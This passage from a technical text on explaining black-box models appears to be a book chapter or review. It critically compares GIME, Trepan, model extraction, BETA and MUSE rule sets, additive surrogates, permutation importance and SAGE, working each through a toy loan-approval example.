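Θ stands for all the explanations and Ψ for all the regions. The last term penalises regions that are hard for people to understand. The probabilities for each input add up to 1, so GIME cannot improve its score by leaving difficult inputs out of every region.

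### Regions as directions

Gao and colleagues wanted regions that involve few features, so that people can understand them, and that reflect how features occur together. They considered a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution unsuitable for both purposes. Its density is undefined when a feature's variance is zero, so they saw no good way to drop features from it. Modelling the relationships between features would also require a full covariance matrix, which has about 950 million distinct numbers per region for the 43,548 words in one of their datasets.

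They use the von Mises-Fisher distribution instead. It first divides each input by its length, which puts all inputs on the surface of a sphere, and then favours inputs that point in roughly the same direction as a vector φ<sub>k</sub> of length 1:

$$p(x \mid \psi_k) = C(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\tau\,\phi_k^{T}\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

A larger concentration τ makes the region narrower. C(τ) is a complicated constant, but all regions share the same τ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

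$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(\tau\,\phi_k^{T}x_i/\lVert x_i\rVert)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\tau\,\phi_{k'}^{T}x_i/\lVert x_i\rVert)}$$

The user can interpret a region by reading its direction vector. Inputs in the region tend to have high values for features with large positive entries and low values for features with large negative entries. A feature with a zero entry doesn't affect whether an input belongs to the region.

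The case against the Gaussian is weaker than it looks. A feature with zero variance never changes, which is different from being irrelevant. We could make a feature irrelevant by giving it the same independent bell curve in every region, so that it cancels in Bayes' rule. The von Mises-Fisher distribution doesn't model correlations in much detail either. It is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, centred on φ<sub>k</sub> and restricted to the sphere. Its practical advantage is that it needs one number per feature and allows zeros. Gao and colleagues don't report results for GIME with Gaussian regions, so we can't tell how much the choice matters.

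### Alternating between explanations and regions

GIME starts by sorting the inputs into K groups with K-means, a standard clustering method that puts inputs with similar features together, and fits an explanation to each group. It then repeats two steps:

1. Keep the explanations fixed and adjust the regions by gradient descent, so that each input moves towards the explanation that fits it best.
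2. Keep the regions fixed and refit the explanations with K-LASSO, the procedure that LIME uses to select a limited number of features.

Gao and colleagues found that alternating was more stable and gave better solutions than running gradient descent on everything at once.

The loan example shows how the steps help each other. For simplicity, let each applicant's neighbourhood contain only that applicant. GIME's explanations have no constant term, so a single explanation has the form aA + bB. The best a is the average of AB × A, which equals the average of B. That average is zero. The best b is zero for the same reason, so a single explanation gives every applicant a score of 0.

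With two groups, salaried people might make up 60% of the first and 40% of the second. The best explanations for the groups are then 0.2A and -0.2A, respectively. For a salaried applicant, the squared error is 0.64 with 0.2A and 1.44 with -0.2A, so the next step moves salaried people towards the first group and self-employed people towards the second. Refitting the explanations brings their slopes closer to +1 and -1, which makes the next adjustment of the regions clearer.

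The process ends with one region pointing along +B, with the explanation A, and one pointing along -B, with the explanation -A. These explanations mean that a long loan helps salaried people and hurts self-employed people, which is exactly right for all four kinds of applicant.

Membership remains a matter of probability. The applicant with A = B = +1 has a length of √2, so at a concentration of 3 the two exponents are +3/√2 and -3/√2, or about ±2.12. The probability of the correct group is

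$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-6/\sqrt{2}}} \approx 0.986$$

and by symmetry it is the same for the other applicants. The remaining 1.4% pulls the best slopes in slightly, from ±1 to ±0.97. If the neighbourhoods also include people who differ in one fact, with weight w, and in both, with weight w², then with hard groups the slopes shrink to ±(1 - w)/(1 + w). The signs and the decisions stay correct for any w below 1.

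Regions along +A and -A, with the explanations B and -B, would be just as accurate. One auditor might therefore report that the model treats salaried and self-employed people differently, while another reports that it treats long and short loans differently. Both would be right, but they may not realise they are describing the same model.

GIME can also get stuck in its starting groups. Suppose the lender records a third fact that the model ignores, coded as +3 or -3. K-means would split the applicants by this fact because it separates them most. Each group would then contain all four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, and both groups' explanations would be zero. Moving an applicant from one group to the other would not change the loss, so GIME would keep the starting groups. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but the example shows why feature scale still matters when a method learns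 its regions.

### Fidelity on new inputs

Gao and colleagues tested GIME on six public datasets. On the text datasets, the black box was BERT, a language model from 2018. On the tabular datasets, it was support vector regression, which adapts the support vector machine to predict numbers.

| Dataset | Task | Training records | Features | Groups (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | positive or negative film review | 7,000 | 43,548 | 20 |
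| Subjectivity | subjective or objective sentence | 7,000 | 17,478 | 20 |
| 20 Newsgroup | Christianity or atheism | 1,079 | 17,980 | 10 |
| AutoMPG | a car's fuel consumption | 274 | 7 | 4 |
| Wine Quality | quality from chemical tests | 1,119 | 11 | 10 |
| Communities | local crime | 1,395 | 100 | 10 |

Every method could use the same number of explanations, each with five non-zero weights for tabular data and 50 for text. LIME and MAPLE, both local methods, chose theirs with submodular pick. Two other baselines cluster and explain in separate steps. Cluster-then-explain groups the inputs with K-means and fits an explanation to each group. Explain-then-cluster computes local explanations, clusters them and averages the explanations in each cluster.

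The simulated user applied the most likely explanation to ten perturbed versions of each test input. Most of the baselines have no rule for choosing that explanation, so the researchers tried three rules and kept whichever did best on validation data. The table gives accuracy (agreement with BERT's labels; higher is better) for text and root mean square error (lower is better) for tabular data.

| Method | Polarity | Subjectivity | 20 Newsgroup | AutoMPG | Wine Quality | Communities |
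|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| MAPLE | 0.718 | 0.634 | 0.777 | 0.175 | 0.371 | 0.282 |
| MAME | – | – | – | 0.212 | 0.356 | 0.493 |
| Explain-then-cluster | 0.739 | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.368 | 0.346 | 0.515 |
| Cluster-then-explain | 0.630 | 0.655 | 0.686 | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| GIME | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.127 | 0.236 | 0.240 |

MAME has no text results because it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB. GIME was best on every dataset. On the tabular datasets, it reduced error by 15% to 19% compared with the best baseline. On the text datasets, it improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points and also had the lowest error, although the difference on Subjectivity was small (0.365 against 0.370).

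The comparison with cluster-then-explain is the most informative. GIME starts from the same kind of K-means groups, so its advantage shows roughly what learning the regions adds. On Polarity, accuracy rose from 0.630 with cluster-then-explain to 0.774 with GIME. K-means puts reviews that share words in the same group, but shared words probably have little to do with how BERT judges the reviews. K-means groups were a better starting point on the three tabular datasets, where cluster-then-explain beat explain-then-cluster every time.

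Gao and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report that GIME's improvements over all baselines are statistically significant. The standard deviations for accuracy are at most 1.2 percentage points and probably reflect variation between runs more than the choice of test records. GIME's lead of 0.9 points on Subjectivity, measured on 1,500 test sentences, could easily shrink on a new sample. Even the best summary of BERT's behaviour on Polarity is wrong for more than one in five perturbed reviews.

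#### The number of groups and the coverage

On the newsgroup articles, the researchers varied the number of groups, K, from 5 to 25. GIME did better than the baselines throughout. Its fidelity rose at first, then slowly declined beyond 15 groups. More groups should fit the training data at least as well, so the decline suggests overfitting. With 25 groups, each has an average of 43 training articles, fewer than the 50 non-zero weights in its explanation. The perturbed versions add data, but they are all derived from the same articles.

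In another test, an article counted as covered only if its highest group probability passed a threshold, which was raised until only 20% of articles were covered. GIME's fidelity increased steadily as coverage fell, while MAPLE's sometimes did not. A user can therefore treat a low probability as a warning that the explanation may not apply. A high probability is less reassuring, since it only shows that one of the K regions fits better than the others. A salaried applicant unlike anyone in the training data can still get a probability near 1, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and there is no "none of these" group.

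### Reading the groups

The summary of the AutoMPG model shows what a user gets. GIME divided the cars into four groups:

| Group | Share of cars | Effect of the number of cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| US cars with many cylinders | 43% | noticeable |
| Japanese cars with small displacement | 19% | noticeable |
| European cars with low acceleration values | 19% | almost none |
| US cars with few cylinders | 19% | almost none |

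The features had the least overall effect on predictions for US cars with many cylinders. Gao and colleagues checked this and found that the predictions varied less in this group than in any other, even though it was the largest. They also found that in the two groups where cylinders had almost no effect, cylinder count correlated less with the predictions than any other feature did. These checks support the summary, though they use the same model outputs that GIME was fitted to.

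The two largest groups on Polarity were reviews that discuss the plot and reviews that describe the film in general terms. The explanation for the plot group included "funniest" and "ridiculous", while the general group's included "best" and "worst". A reader would probably have guessed that these words matter, but learns from the groups that different words matter in different kinds of review.

### The user study

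Gao and colleagues also hired five native English speakers to use the explanations. The participants studied each method's explanations and its information about where they apply. This information was each region's direction vector for GIME, each group's centre for cluster-then-explain and MAME, and an example for MAPLE. They then saw five test inputs, matched each one to an explanation and predicted the model's output. On AutoMPG, they only had to choose one of four ranges for the output.

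Each score therefore rests on 25 answers. The table converts the published proportions into numbers of correct answers.

| Method | Polarity, matched | Polarity, predicted | AutoMPG, matched | AutoMPG, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Explain-then-cluster | 19 | 17 | – | – |
| MAME | – | – | 20 | 19 |
| Cluster-then-explain | 17 | 16 | 21 | 19 |
| GIME | 23 | 21 | 24 | 23 |

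GIME came first in all four columns, but by small margins. On predicting Polarity, it scored 0.84 and MAPLE scored 0.76, a difference of two answers. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size even if every answer were independent, and answers from the same person are not. The matching scores are also hard to compare because each method has its own rule for what counts as a correct match.

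The study has no group that worked without explanations. This is a particular problem for film reviews, because participants could read a review, judge whether it was positive and assume that BERT agreed, so some of their correct predictions may not have come from the explanations. The AutoMPG results avoid most of this problem, but GIME led MAPLE by only three answers on that dataset.

### What the form of the summary rules out

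GIME's regions depend only on the direction of an input's feature vector, not its length. If the features measure distance from the average, an applicant who is one standard deviation above average in both age and income gets the same region probabilities as one who is three above in both. Suppose the model approves the first (+1) and refuses the second (-1). No set of regions can separate them, and no linear explanation without a constant can change sign between them, so GIME must get one wrong. Close to the average, a tiny change in one feature can reverse the direction, so nearly identical applicants can get very different probabilities. Ignoring length makes more sense for text, where a long review and a short one with the same mix of words should probably get the same explanation.

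Leaving out the constant term can also make a simple model look complicated. Suppose a lender approves everybody. A single explanation in the published form, which has no constant, would give every applicant a score of 0. Two explanations, B for salaried people and -B for the self-employed, reproduce every approval but attribute them to employment, which the model ignores. Adding a constant to each explanation would fix this.

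The user must also choose K, and the value that gives the best fidelity depends on the model and the amount of data. The evidence comes from one language model and one kind of regression model, both old and small by current standards. The framework can in principle extend other local explanation methods, but the experiments used only linear explanations.

### Aggregation or direct learning?

Although Gao and colleagues present GIME as an extension of local explanation methods, it doesn't aggregate local explanations, because it never computes any. We can see this by collecting all the terms in the objective that involve explanation k:

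$$\sum_{x'} W_k(x')\bigl(f(x') - \theta_k^{T}x'\bigr)^2, \qquad W_k(x') = \sum_i p_{ik}\,\omega(x_i,x')$$

Here x′ runs over all the perturbed inputs, and ω is zero if x′ is outside the neighbourhood of x<sub>i</sub>. This is an ordinary weighted regression on the black box's outputs. Locality affects only which inputs GIME queries and their weights. GIME is therefore direct learning with a local loss, as is cluster-then-explain, while explain-then-cluster is aggregation.

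Skipping local explanations helped in some experiments but not in others. GIME beat explain-then-cluster on all six datasets, but cluster-then-explain, which also skips local explanations, had lower accuracy than explain-then-cluster on all three text datasets. Learning the regions along with the explanations seems to matter more than skipping local explanations.

### Other ways to learn both parts

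Some related methods make the regions easier to read. *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (2021) describes a method that partitions computer incidents into subgroups, each with a description and a shared explanation. In one small example, it reduced seven explanations to three. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) cuts the input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each. It queries the black box at points spread evenly over the space and keeps splitting each box until its linear model accounts for at least 95% of the variation there or too few points remain. The number of regions therefore depends on the fit rather than being set by the user.

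Anyone can check whether an applicant falls inside a box such as "aged 20 to 40 with an income above 30,000", but a slanted boundary may need many boxes. Visani and colleagues used a rank correlation within each box to test whether the features with the largest attributions also affected the predictions most. GLEAMS scored 0.77 and SHAP 0.53 for a neural network trained on wine data, but GLEAMS scored 0.01 and SHAP 0.55 for one trained on Parkinson's disease data. The researchers think GLEAMS scored lower on the Parkinson's data because it has more features, and that more queries would help.

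*SLISEMAP* (2022) introduces a method that produces a map instead of a fixed number of groups. The method finds a position and a local model for every record at the same time, so that records with similar local models end up close together (*Using Slisemap to interpret physical data*, 2023). *ExplainReduce* builds on the observation that most records on such a map could use a neighbour's local model with almost no loss of fidelity, and looks for a small set of proxies. The map shows where the model's behaviour changes, but a position on it is not a condition on the original features.

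Another approach is to train a readable model of this form from the start. In a mixture of experts, an assignment module sends each input to one of several simple models, the experts. Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) train both parts together in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, using the true outcomes instead of a black box's outputs. They add terms to the loss that keep every expert in use and encourage the experts to differ. Their results for predicting shop sales show how much readable regions can cost:

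| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| One linear model | 1,499 |
| 20 linear experts, linear assignment | 1,299 |
| 20 linear experts, neural network assignment | 671 |
| Neural network | 458 |

When a neural network chooses the expert, a reader can follow each formula but not why it applies. On several time-series datasets, however, choosing the expert with a readable method was about as accurate as using a neural network.

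Ismail and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict how a change in the input would affect the sales forecast, and collected 77 answers. People were right 69% of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42% of the time with SHAP. But the SHAP explanations described a neural network while the others described the mixture itself, so some of the difference may come from the mixture being easier to predict.

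Cheng, Na and Li (2026) argue in *REALM* against learning the regions and their formulas together, because the assignment to regions can account for much of the prediction, making it unclear whether a result comes from the region or the formula. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is exactly linear among inputs with the same on-off pattern. A deep network has far too many patterns to read, so REALM trains a wide network with a single hidden layer to imitate it, clusters the simpler network's patterns and fits a linear model in each cluster. It then uses a logistic regression to describe which features lead to which cluster.

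To test whether the linear models improved performance, Cheng and colleagues replaced each one with the average outcome or the share of each class in its region. Performance fell on all six datasets. The same test would be useful for GIME, because its regions could separate positive reviews from negative ones with little contribution from the explanations. REALM's regions come from the network that imitates the original, so they are not exactly the original network's regions. Its linear models are fitted mainly to true outcomes, so the published results measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

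The best number of regions varied widely across datasets. On hourly bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with ten regions and rose after that, much as GIME's fidelity fell beyond 15 groups. On house prices and forest types, performance kept improving up to 200 regions, the largest number tested. Cheng and colleagues used 150 regions for the house prices, more than most people would read. The logistic regression also identified the correct region less reliably on house prices than on any other dataset. But when they used it to assign inputs to regions and refitted the linear models, performance fell by at most 1.6% on any dataset and improved slightly on two. The logistic regression's formula has the same form as GIME's except for constant terms and the division by length, so a simple assignment rule can work well even when a more complex method finds the regions.

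## Learning a global summary directly

Auditors who can query a black box don't have to explain any single decision first. They can run the model on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a readable model on the resulting table. The objective resembles LIME's without the neighbourhood:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; E_{x \sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(x), g(x))\bigr] + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the black box, G is a class of readable models, ℓ measures disagreement, and Ω penalises complexity. This objective averages over a distribution P that should resemble the inputs the model will receive, whereas LIME gives more weight to inputs near one applicant. The choice of G and P largely determines what the summary can show.

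### Trees grown from queries

The best-known early method is Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data as the tree grows. One of their datasets had 468 records, so four levels of even splits would leave about 29 in each group. Trepan avoids this shortage by generating new inputs and having the network label them. At each node, it generates inputs that meet every condition on the path from the top of the tree, and it uses at least 1,000 labelled inputs to choose each split.

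Trepan always expands the node n with the most fidelity to gain:

$$\text{priority}(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 20% of inputs and is 95% faithful has a priority of 0.01, so Trepan expands it before a node that receives 1% of inputs and is 50% faithful, which has a priority of 0.005. A node becomes a leaf once Trepan estimates with high confidence that nearly all inputs there get the same output. Trepan stops growing the tree at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

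A split can test whether at least m of n conditions hold, for example at least two of "long loan", "salaried" and "has a guarantor". Trepan finds these m-of-n splits by starting from the best single condition and adding others while the split improves.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes, ordinary tree | Internal nodes, Trepan |
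|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The ordinary trees come from C4.5, a standard algorithm. Trepan's trees were smaller and predicted the true labels better, although they learned from the network instead of the labels. Craven and Shavlik found the difference in accuracy statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. On that dataset, Trepan's tree matched the true labels (87.6%) more often than it matched the network it was supposed to describe (85.7%). Node counts slightly understate the size of Trepan's trees, since one m-of-n split can list many conditions. On every dataset except protein coding, its trees contained slightly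 or considerably more conditions in total than C4.5's.

One weakness of Trepan is that it ignores correlations between features when it generates inputs. It draws each feature separately from that feature's values in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path. If 80% of applicants are either salaried with long loans or self-employed with short ones, Trepan still generates all four combinations of employment and loan length equally often, so half of its inputs represent the other 20% of applicants.

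In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. Each curve can cover a different cluster of people, which preserves some of the correlation. Their algorithm then draws new inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies a node's conditions. It imitated the black box better than CART, another standard tree algorithm, in all twelve tests on seven datasets and control problems. Some gains were tiny (0.970 against 0.967 for a forest that classifies skin diseases) and others were large (a squared error of 0.56 against 1.66 for a controller that swings a pendulum). The paper did not compare the algorithm with Trepan.

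Bastani and colleagues also checked whether repeated runs give the same tree, which few researchers in this field do. They extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them node by node. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical. With 20,000, 67% were, so two auditors would still find different questions at about a third of the nodes. For an older method that samples less efficiently, the figures were 22% and 25%.

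### The split with no gain

A greedy algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit, and the loan model offers none. Bastani and colleagues measure the benefit by Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random inputs at a node get different outputs, weighted by the node's share of all inputs. At the top of the loan tree it is ½. After a split on loan length, each half still contains as many approvals as refusals:

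$$\text{gain} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$$

Splitting on employment gives the same result. Yet a tree that splits on both features is exact. The published algorithm stops when the best gain is zero, so with unlimited data it would return a single leaf and give everybody the same answer. With a finite sample, chance makes one split look slightly useful, and the algorithm stumbles into the right tree at the next level. Bastani and colleagues prove that their trees approach the ideal greedy tree as the sample grows, but here the ideal greedy tree is the useless one. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the best split is unique.)

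Trepan does better because it keeps splitting even when the gain is zero; a node with mixed outputs cannot become a leaf until the tree reaches its size limit. Its search for m-of-n splits can also find the interaction. Starting from "long loan", it can try "both long loan and salaried", which isolates a group containing only approvals and gains 0.31 bits of information. One or two more splits make the tree exact.

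The search is less likely to succeed if the lender also records facts that the model ignores. With ten such facts, all twelve tie at zero gain, and because the search only extends the condition it starts from, it has a one in six chance of starting from a relevant one. If the decision also depends on the guarantor (A × B × C), no pair of facts has any gain either. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) argues more generally that greedy construction can approximate a model poorly, especially with shallow trees, and reports poor results for a tree extracted with active sampling.

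REALM, a 2026 method by Cheng and colleagues, can't choose a bad first split because it defines its regions by which of a network's hidden units are on or off. A network with only two hidden units can compute A × B exactly. If training finds such a network, the units' on-off patterns separate the two kinds of approval from each other and from the refusals. However, REALM's published figures measure accuracy, so they can't replace Trepan's fidelity figures.

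### Rule sets with one objective

Another way to avoid greedy splitting is to judge whole sets of rules. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) trains classifiers made of independent if-then rules. A reader can understand each rule without reading the others, whereas the third rule in an if-else list applies only if the first two do not. Those classifiers learn from true labels. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) adapts the idea to explain a black box, using a method called BETA that learns from the black box's outputs.

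A BETA rule has three parts: an outer condition q that marks a region, an inner condition s, and an output c. For the loan model, one rule would be "if salaried: if the loan is long, approve". BETA chooses a set R of such rules to solve

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{R}\quad & \lambda_1\,[P_{\max} - \text{conditions}(R)] + \lambda_2\,[O_{\max} - \text{feature overlap}(R)] \\ & + \lambda_3\,[O'_{\max} - \text{rule overlap}(R)] + \lambda_4\,\text{cover}(R) + \lambda_5\,[F_{\max} - \text{disagreement}(R)]\end{aligned}$$

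subject to limits on the number of rules, the number of regions and the length of any condition. The terms work as follows:

- Conditions are counted over all rules, with the outer ones counted again for every rule they introduce.
- Feature overlap counts features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition, so that regions and reasons stay distinct.
- Rule overlap counts the records that two rules both cover.
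- Cover is the number of records that at least one rule covers.
- Disagreement counts the records that a rule covers but labels differently from the black box.

The constants with "max" are upper bounds that keep every term positive, and the user sets the weights λ or tunes them by cross-validation.

The candidate conditions come from frequent itemset mining, which ignores the outputs and lists combinations of feature values that many records share. "Salaried" and "long loan" are each true of half the applicants, so both become candidates even though neither predicts anything alone. BETA can then evaluate them together.

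With 400 applicants, 100 of each kind, four rules, two inside "salaried" and two inside "self-employed", cover everyone, never overlap and always agree with the model. They use eight conditions. Two approval rules plus a default of refusal are just as faithful and use only four conditions, but the rules cover only 200 people. BETA's objective scores the longer version higher if 200λ<sub>4</sub> exceeds 4λ<sub>1</sub>, that is, if covering 50 more people raises the score by more than one extra condition lowers it. Unlike GLocalX's acceptance test, the objective makes this trade-off explicit.

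Finding the best set is NP-hard, so BETA uses a local search that adds, removes and swaps rules. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, give the guarantee for their method MUSE, which has the same objective. With k limits on the rule set, the search reaches at least

$$\frac{1}{k + 2 + 1/k + \delta}$$

of the best possible score, where δ is a small positive number. For three limits, this is a little under one fifth.

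The guarantee is almost meaningless because the score includes the "max" constants, so the case for BETA has to rest on its experiments. With 100 outer and 100 inner candidates, the constant for rule overlap alone is 100 million times the number of records. A set with no rules gets every constant in full, and the best set can outscore it only by the coverage term, which is at most the number of records. With equal weights, the empty set therefore reaches more than 99.999% of the optimum.

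Lakkaraju and Caruana tested BETA on health records of about 33,000 people, labelled by a five-layer neural network that predicts depression. BETA matched the network for about 85% of people with rules that averaged ten conditions, while rival rule methods needed at least 20. It also reached 85% with five regions, while LIME needed about 20 selected explanations. Overlap was between 1% and 2%, and coverage was 95% to 98%. Rules with ten conditions are still long, and the agreement figure has no accompanying baseline that always predicts the more common label.

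In an online study, 33 participants answered questions about the summaries, such as whether they could be certain that a 65-year-old woman would get the label "healthy".

| Summary | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| BETA, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |

Participants answered questions about what follows from the summary, so the scores measure how readable it is. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the summary is wrong. The last row comes from another 11 people, who each saw a version whose regions used the features in the question. This helped them find the answer and ignore everything else.

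MUSE, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, lets users tailor the summary to the features that interest them. A doctor can ask how a model treats people who smoke or exercise, and the method then draws its outer conditions only from those features. This would also settle an ambiguity in GIME, which can divide the loan applicants equally well by employment or by loan length, because the auditor would choose which to use.

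Optimising whole rule sets is slow. Bastani and colleagues could not get the 2016 decision set algorithm to run on a diabetes dataset with 384 features. In *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr later reported an implementation up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original.

### Additive surrogates

Rules suit decisions, but a score that rises smoothly with income is easier to describe with a curve. An additive surrogate gives each feature its own curve and adds them up:

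$$g(x) = c + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Training such a model on the black box's outputs is a form of distillation, the general name for teaching a simpler model to imitate a more complex one. A linear surrogate is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. If the features are independent, the curves that minimise squared error have a simple form:

$$h_i(t) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_i = t\bigr] - E\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

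For the loan model, both curves are flat, so the surrogate gives everyone a score of 0 and explains none of the variation in the outputs. An auditor who checks the fit can easily see this failure.

The surrogate's failure is harder to see if the auditor counts only matching decisions. The model approves 80% of the correlated applicants, and the best additive surrogate for them is a constant 0.6. Read as a decision, this constant means "approve everyone", which matches the model 80% of the time but doesn't explain why the model approves some applicants and rejects others.

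Adding a curve for each pair of features fixes the loan surrogate, because the loan model consists entirely of the term AB. But it also makes the summary longer, and the mortality model's 79 features would form 3,081 pairs.

### Importance from lost performance

Some global summaries don't try to reproduce the model. They give each feature a number for how much worse the predictions get without it. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures the rise in the loss:

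$$\phi_i^{\text{perm}} = E\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(X'_i, X_{-i}),\, Y\bigr)\Bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr]$$

X′<sub>i</sub> is the shuffled value, X<sub>-i</sub> stands for the person's other features, and Y is the target. If Y is the true outcome, the result measures how much a feature helps the model be right. An auditor who only wants to know what the outputs depend on can use the model's own output as Y.

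Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, group measures of global feature importance by which sets of features they examine. Permutation importance and ablation studies both remove one feature from the full set, and ablation studies retrain the model without it. Other measures start with no features and add one. Both approaches can be badly misleading. If two useful features are exact copies, an ablation study makes both look worthless, because the model performs just as well when retrained without one of them. Measures that add a single feature make two features look worthless if they are informative only together.

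Their own measure, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), considers every set. Let f<sub>S</sub> be the model's expected output when we know only the features in S. The predictive power of S is the resulting fall in the loss:

$$v_f(S) = E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

The SAGE value of a feature is its Shapley value in this game, and the values add up to the predictive power of all the features together.

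For the loan model, we use the model's output as Y and the squared error as ℓ. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0, so one feature alone has no predictive power. Knowing both reduces the loss from 1 to 0. Each feature contributes 0 if we reveal it first and 1 if we reveal it second, so SAGE gives each feature the average, 1/2. The table also includes (A + B)/√2, a model without interaction whose output has the same variance.

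| Importance of A | A × B | (A + B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive power alone | 0 | ½ |
| Loss from retraining without it | 1 | ½ |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 1 |
| SAGE | ½ | ½ |

SAGE assigns importance to both features, which is better than a flat additive surrogate, but it can't distinguish a model made entirely of interaction from one with none. Comparing the first two rows does. Permutation importance is twice the loss from retraining because shuffling makes the model predict from wrong values, while retraining without the feature only removes information.

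#### Calculating SAGE

The SAGE algorithm draws a random record and a random order of the features. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one by one, fills in the ones still hidden with values from other records, and measures how much the loss falls at each step. Averaging over many draws gives the SAGE values with confidence intervals. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest values.

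SAGE and other importance measures were tested by retraining models on thousands of random feature subsets and checking whether subsets with higher total importance performed better. SAGE narrowly had the highest correlation between total importance and performance on three of five datasets. On bank marketing data, it scored 0.994 and permutation importance 0.992, while on credit data permutation importance was slightly ahead. Ablation had a correlation of -0.45 on images of handwritten digits, because a model retrained without any one pixel performs about as well. SAGE's advantage over permutation importance is therefore clearer in theory than in these results.

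Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, compared how well SAGE and mean absolute SHAP values identified the six relevant features in synthetic data. With 200 cases of the rarer class per feature, SAGE usually found all six, while SHAP rarely did. With 100 cases per feature, both almost always missed at least one. The XGBoost comparison used only two datasets, so it is weak evidence about real data.

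#### Missing features again

SAGE's definition fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, but the algorithm in the experiments drew them independently of the known ones. The same choice separates the two versions of TreeExplainer, and it can change which features get credit. Suppose a model uses only feature A, and feature B always equals A. The definition gives each feature half the credit, even though the model ignores B, while independent draws give A all of it. Covert and colleagues point out that if a model uses postcodes but not race, independent draws may give race a score of zero although the model depends on a close substitute for it.

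The lender with three loan lengths and three income levels is a worse case. Among applicants who exist, loan length determines the score completely. SAGE correctly gives loan length ½ and income 0 with plausible fill-ins, but it gives them -½ and +1 with independent draws. The independent draws include applicants who don't exist, and the model's scores for them make the prediction worse when we reveal loan length first.

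Even with the right fill-ins, a SAGE score isn't enough to decide which features to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms do not lead to a good subset. *qshap* (2026) offers a newer way to compute scores of this kind for tree models, but it divides R² by the same Shapley rule, so the objection still applies.

### Where the two routes meet

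A partial dependence plot looks like direct learning. The analyst sets one feature to a value t for everybody, queries the model, and plots the average output:

$$\text{PD}_i(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f\bigl(t,\, x^{(j)}_{-i}\bigr)$$

Each term in the sum, as a function of t, is a curve showing the output the model would give one person at every value of feature i. That curve is a local explanation, so the plot is an average of local explanations. In the loan example, every salaried applicant's curve rises from -1 to +1 as the loan gets longer, and every self-employed applicant's curve falls from +1 to -1. The average of these curves is flat, but an analyst who draws them individually before averaging can see the interaction.

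If the features are independent, the partial dependence curve minus the average output is also the best curve for an additive surrogate. The same flat line can then be obtained either by distilling a surrogate, which uses no local explanations, or by aggregating local explanations.

SAGE has a similar double identity. Shapley values are linear in the game they divide, so the average can move inside:

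$$\phi_i(v_f) = E_{X,Y}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{f,X,Y})\bigr], \qquad v_{f,x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y)$$

The right-hand side explains the loss on each record separately and averages the results. All four kinds of loan applicant get ½ for each feature, and so does the average. (The earlier hospital monitoring method explains individual losses too, but it averages losses over possible predictions instead of taking the loss of the average prediction. This is why the loan applicant's values there were 1 and not ½ in size.)

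Covert and colleagues calculated the same SAGE values in two ways: directly, and by explaining each record separately and averaging the results. Explaining records separately took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations. The direct method needs fewer because sampling errors in individual records' explanations don't matter if they average out over the dataset, so it doesn't have to explain any single record accurately.

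### What still separates them

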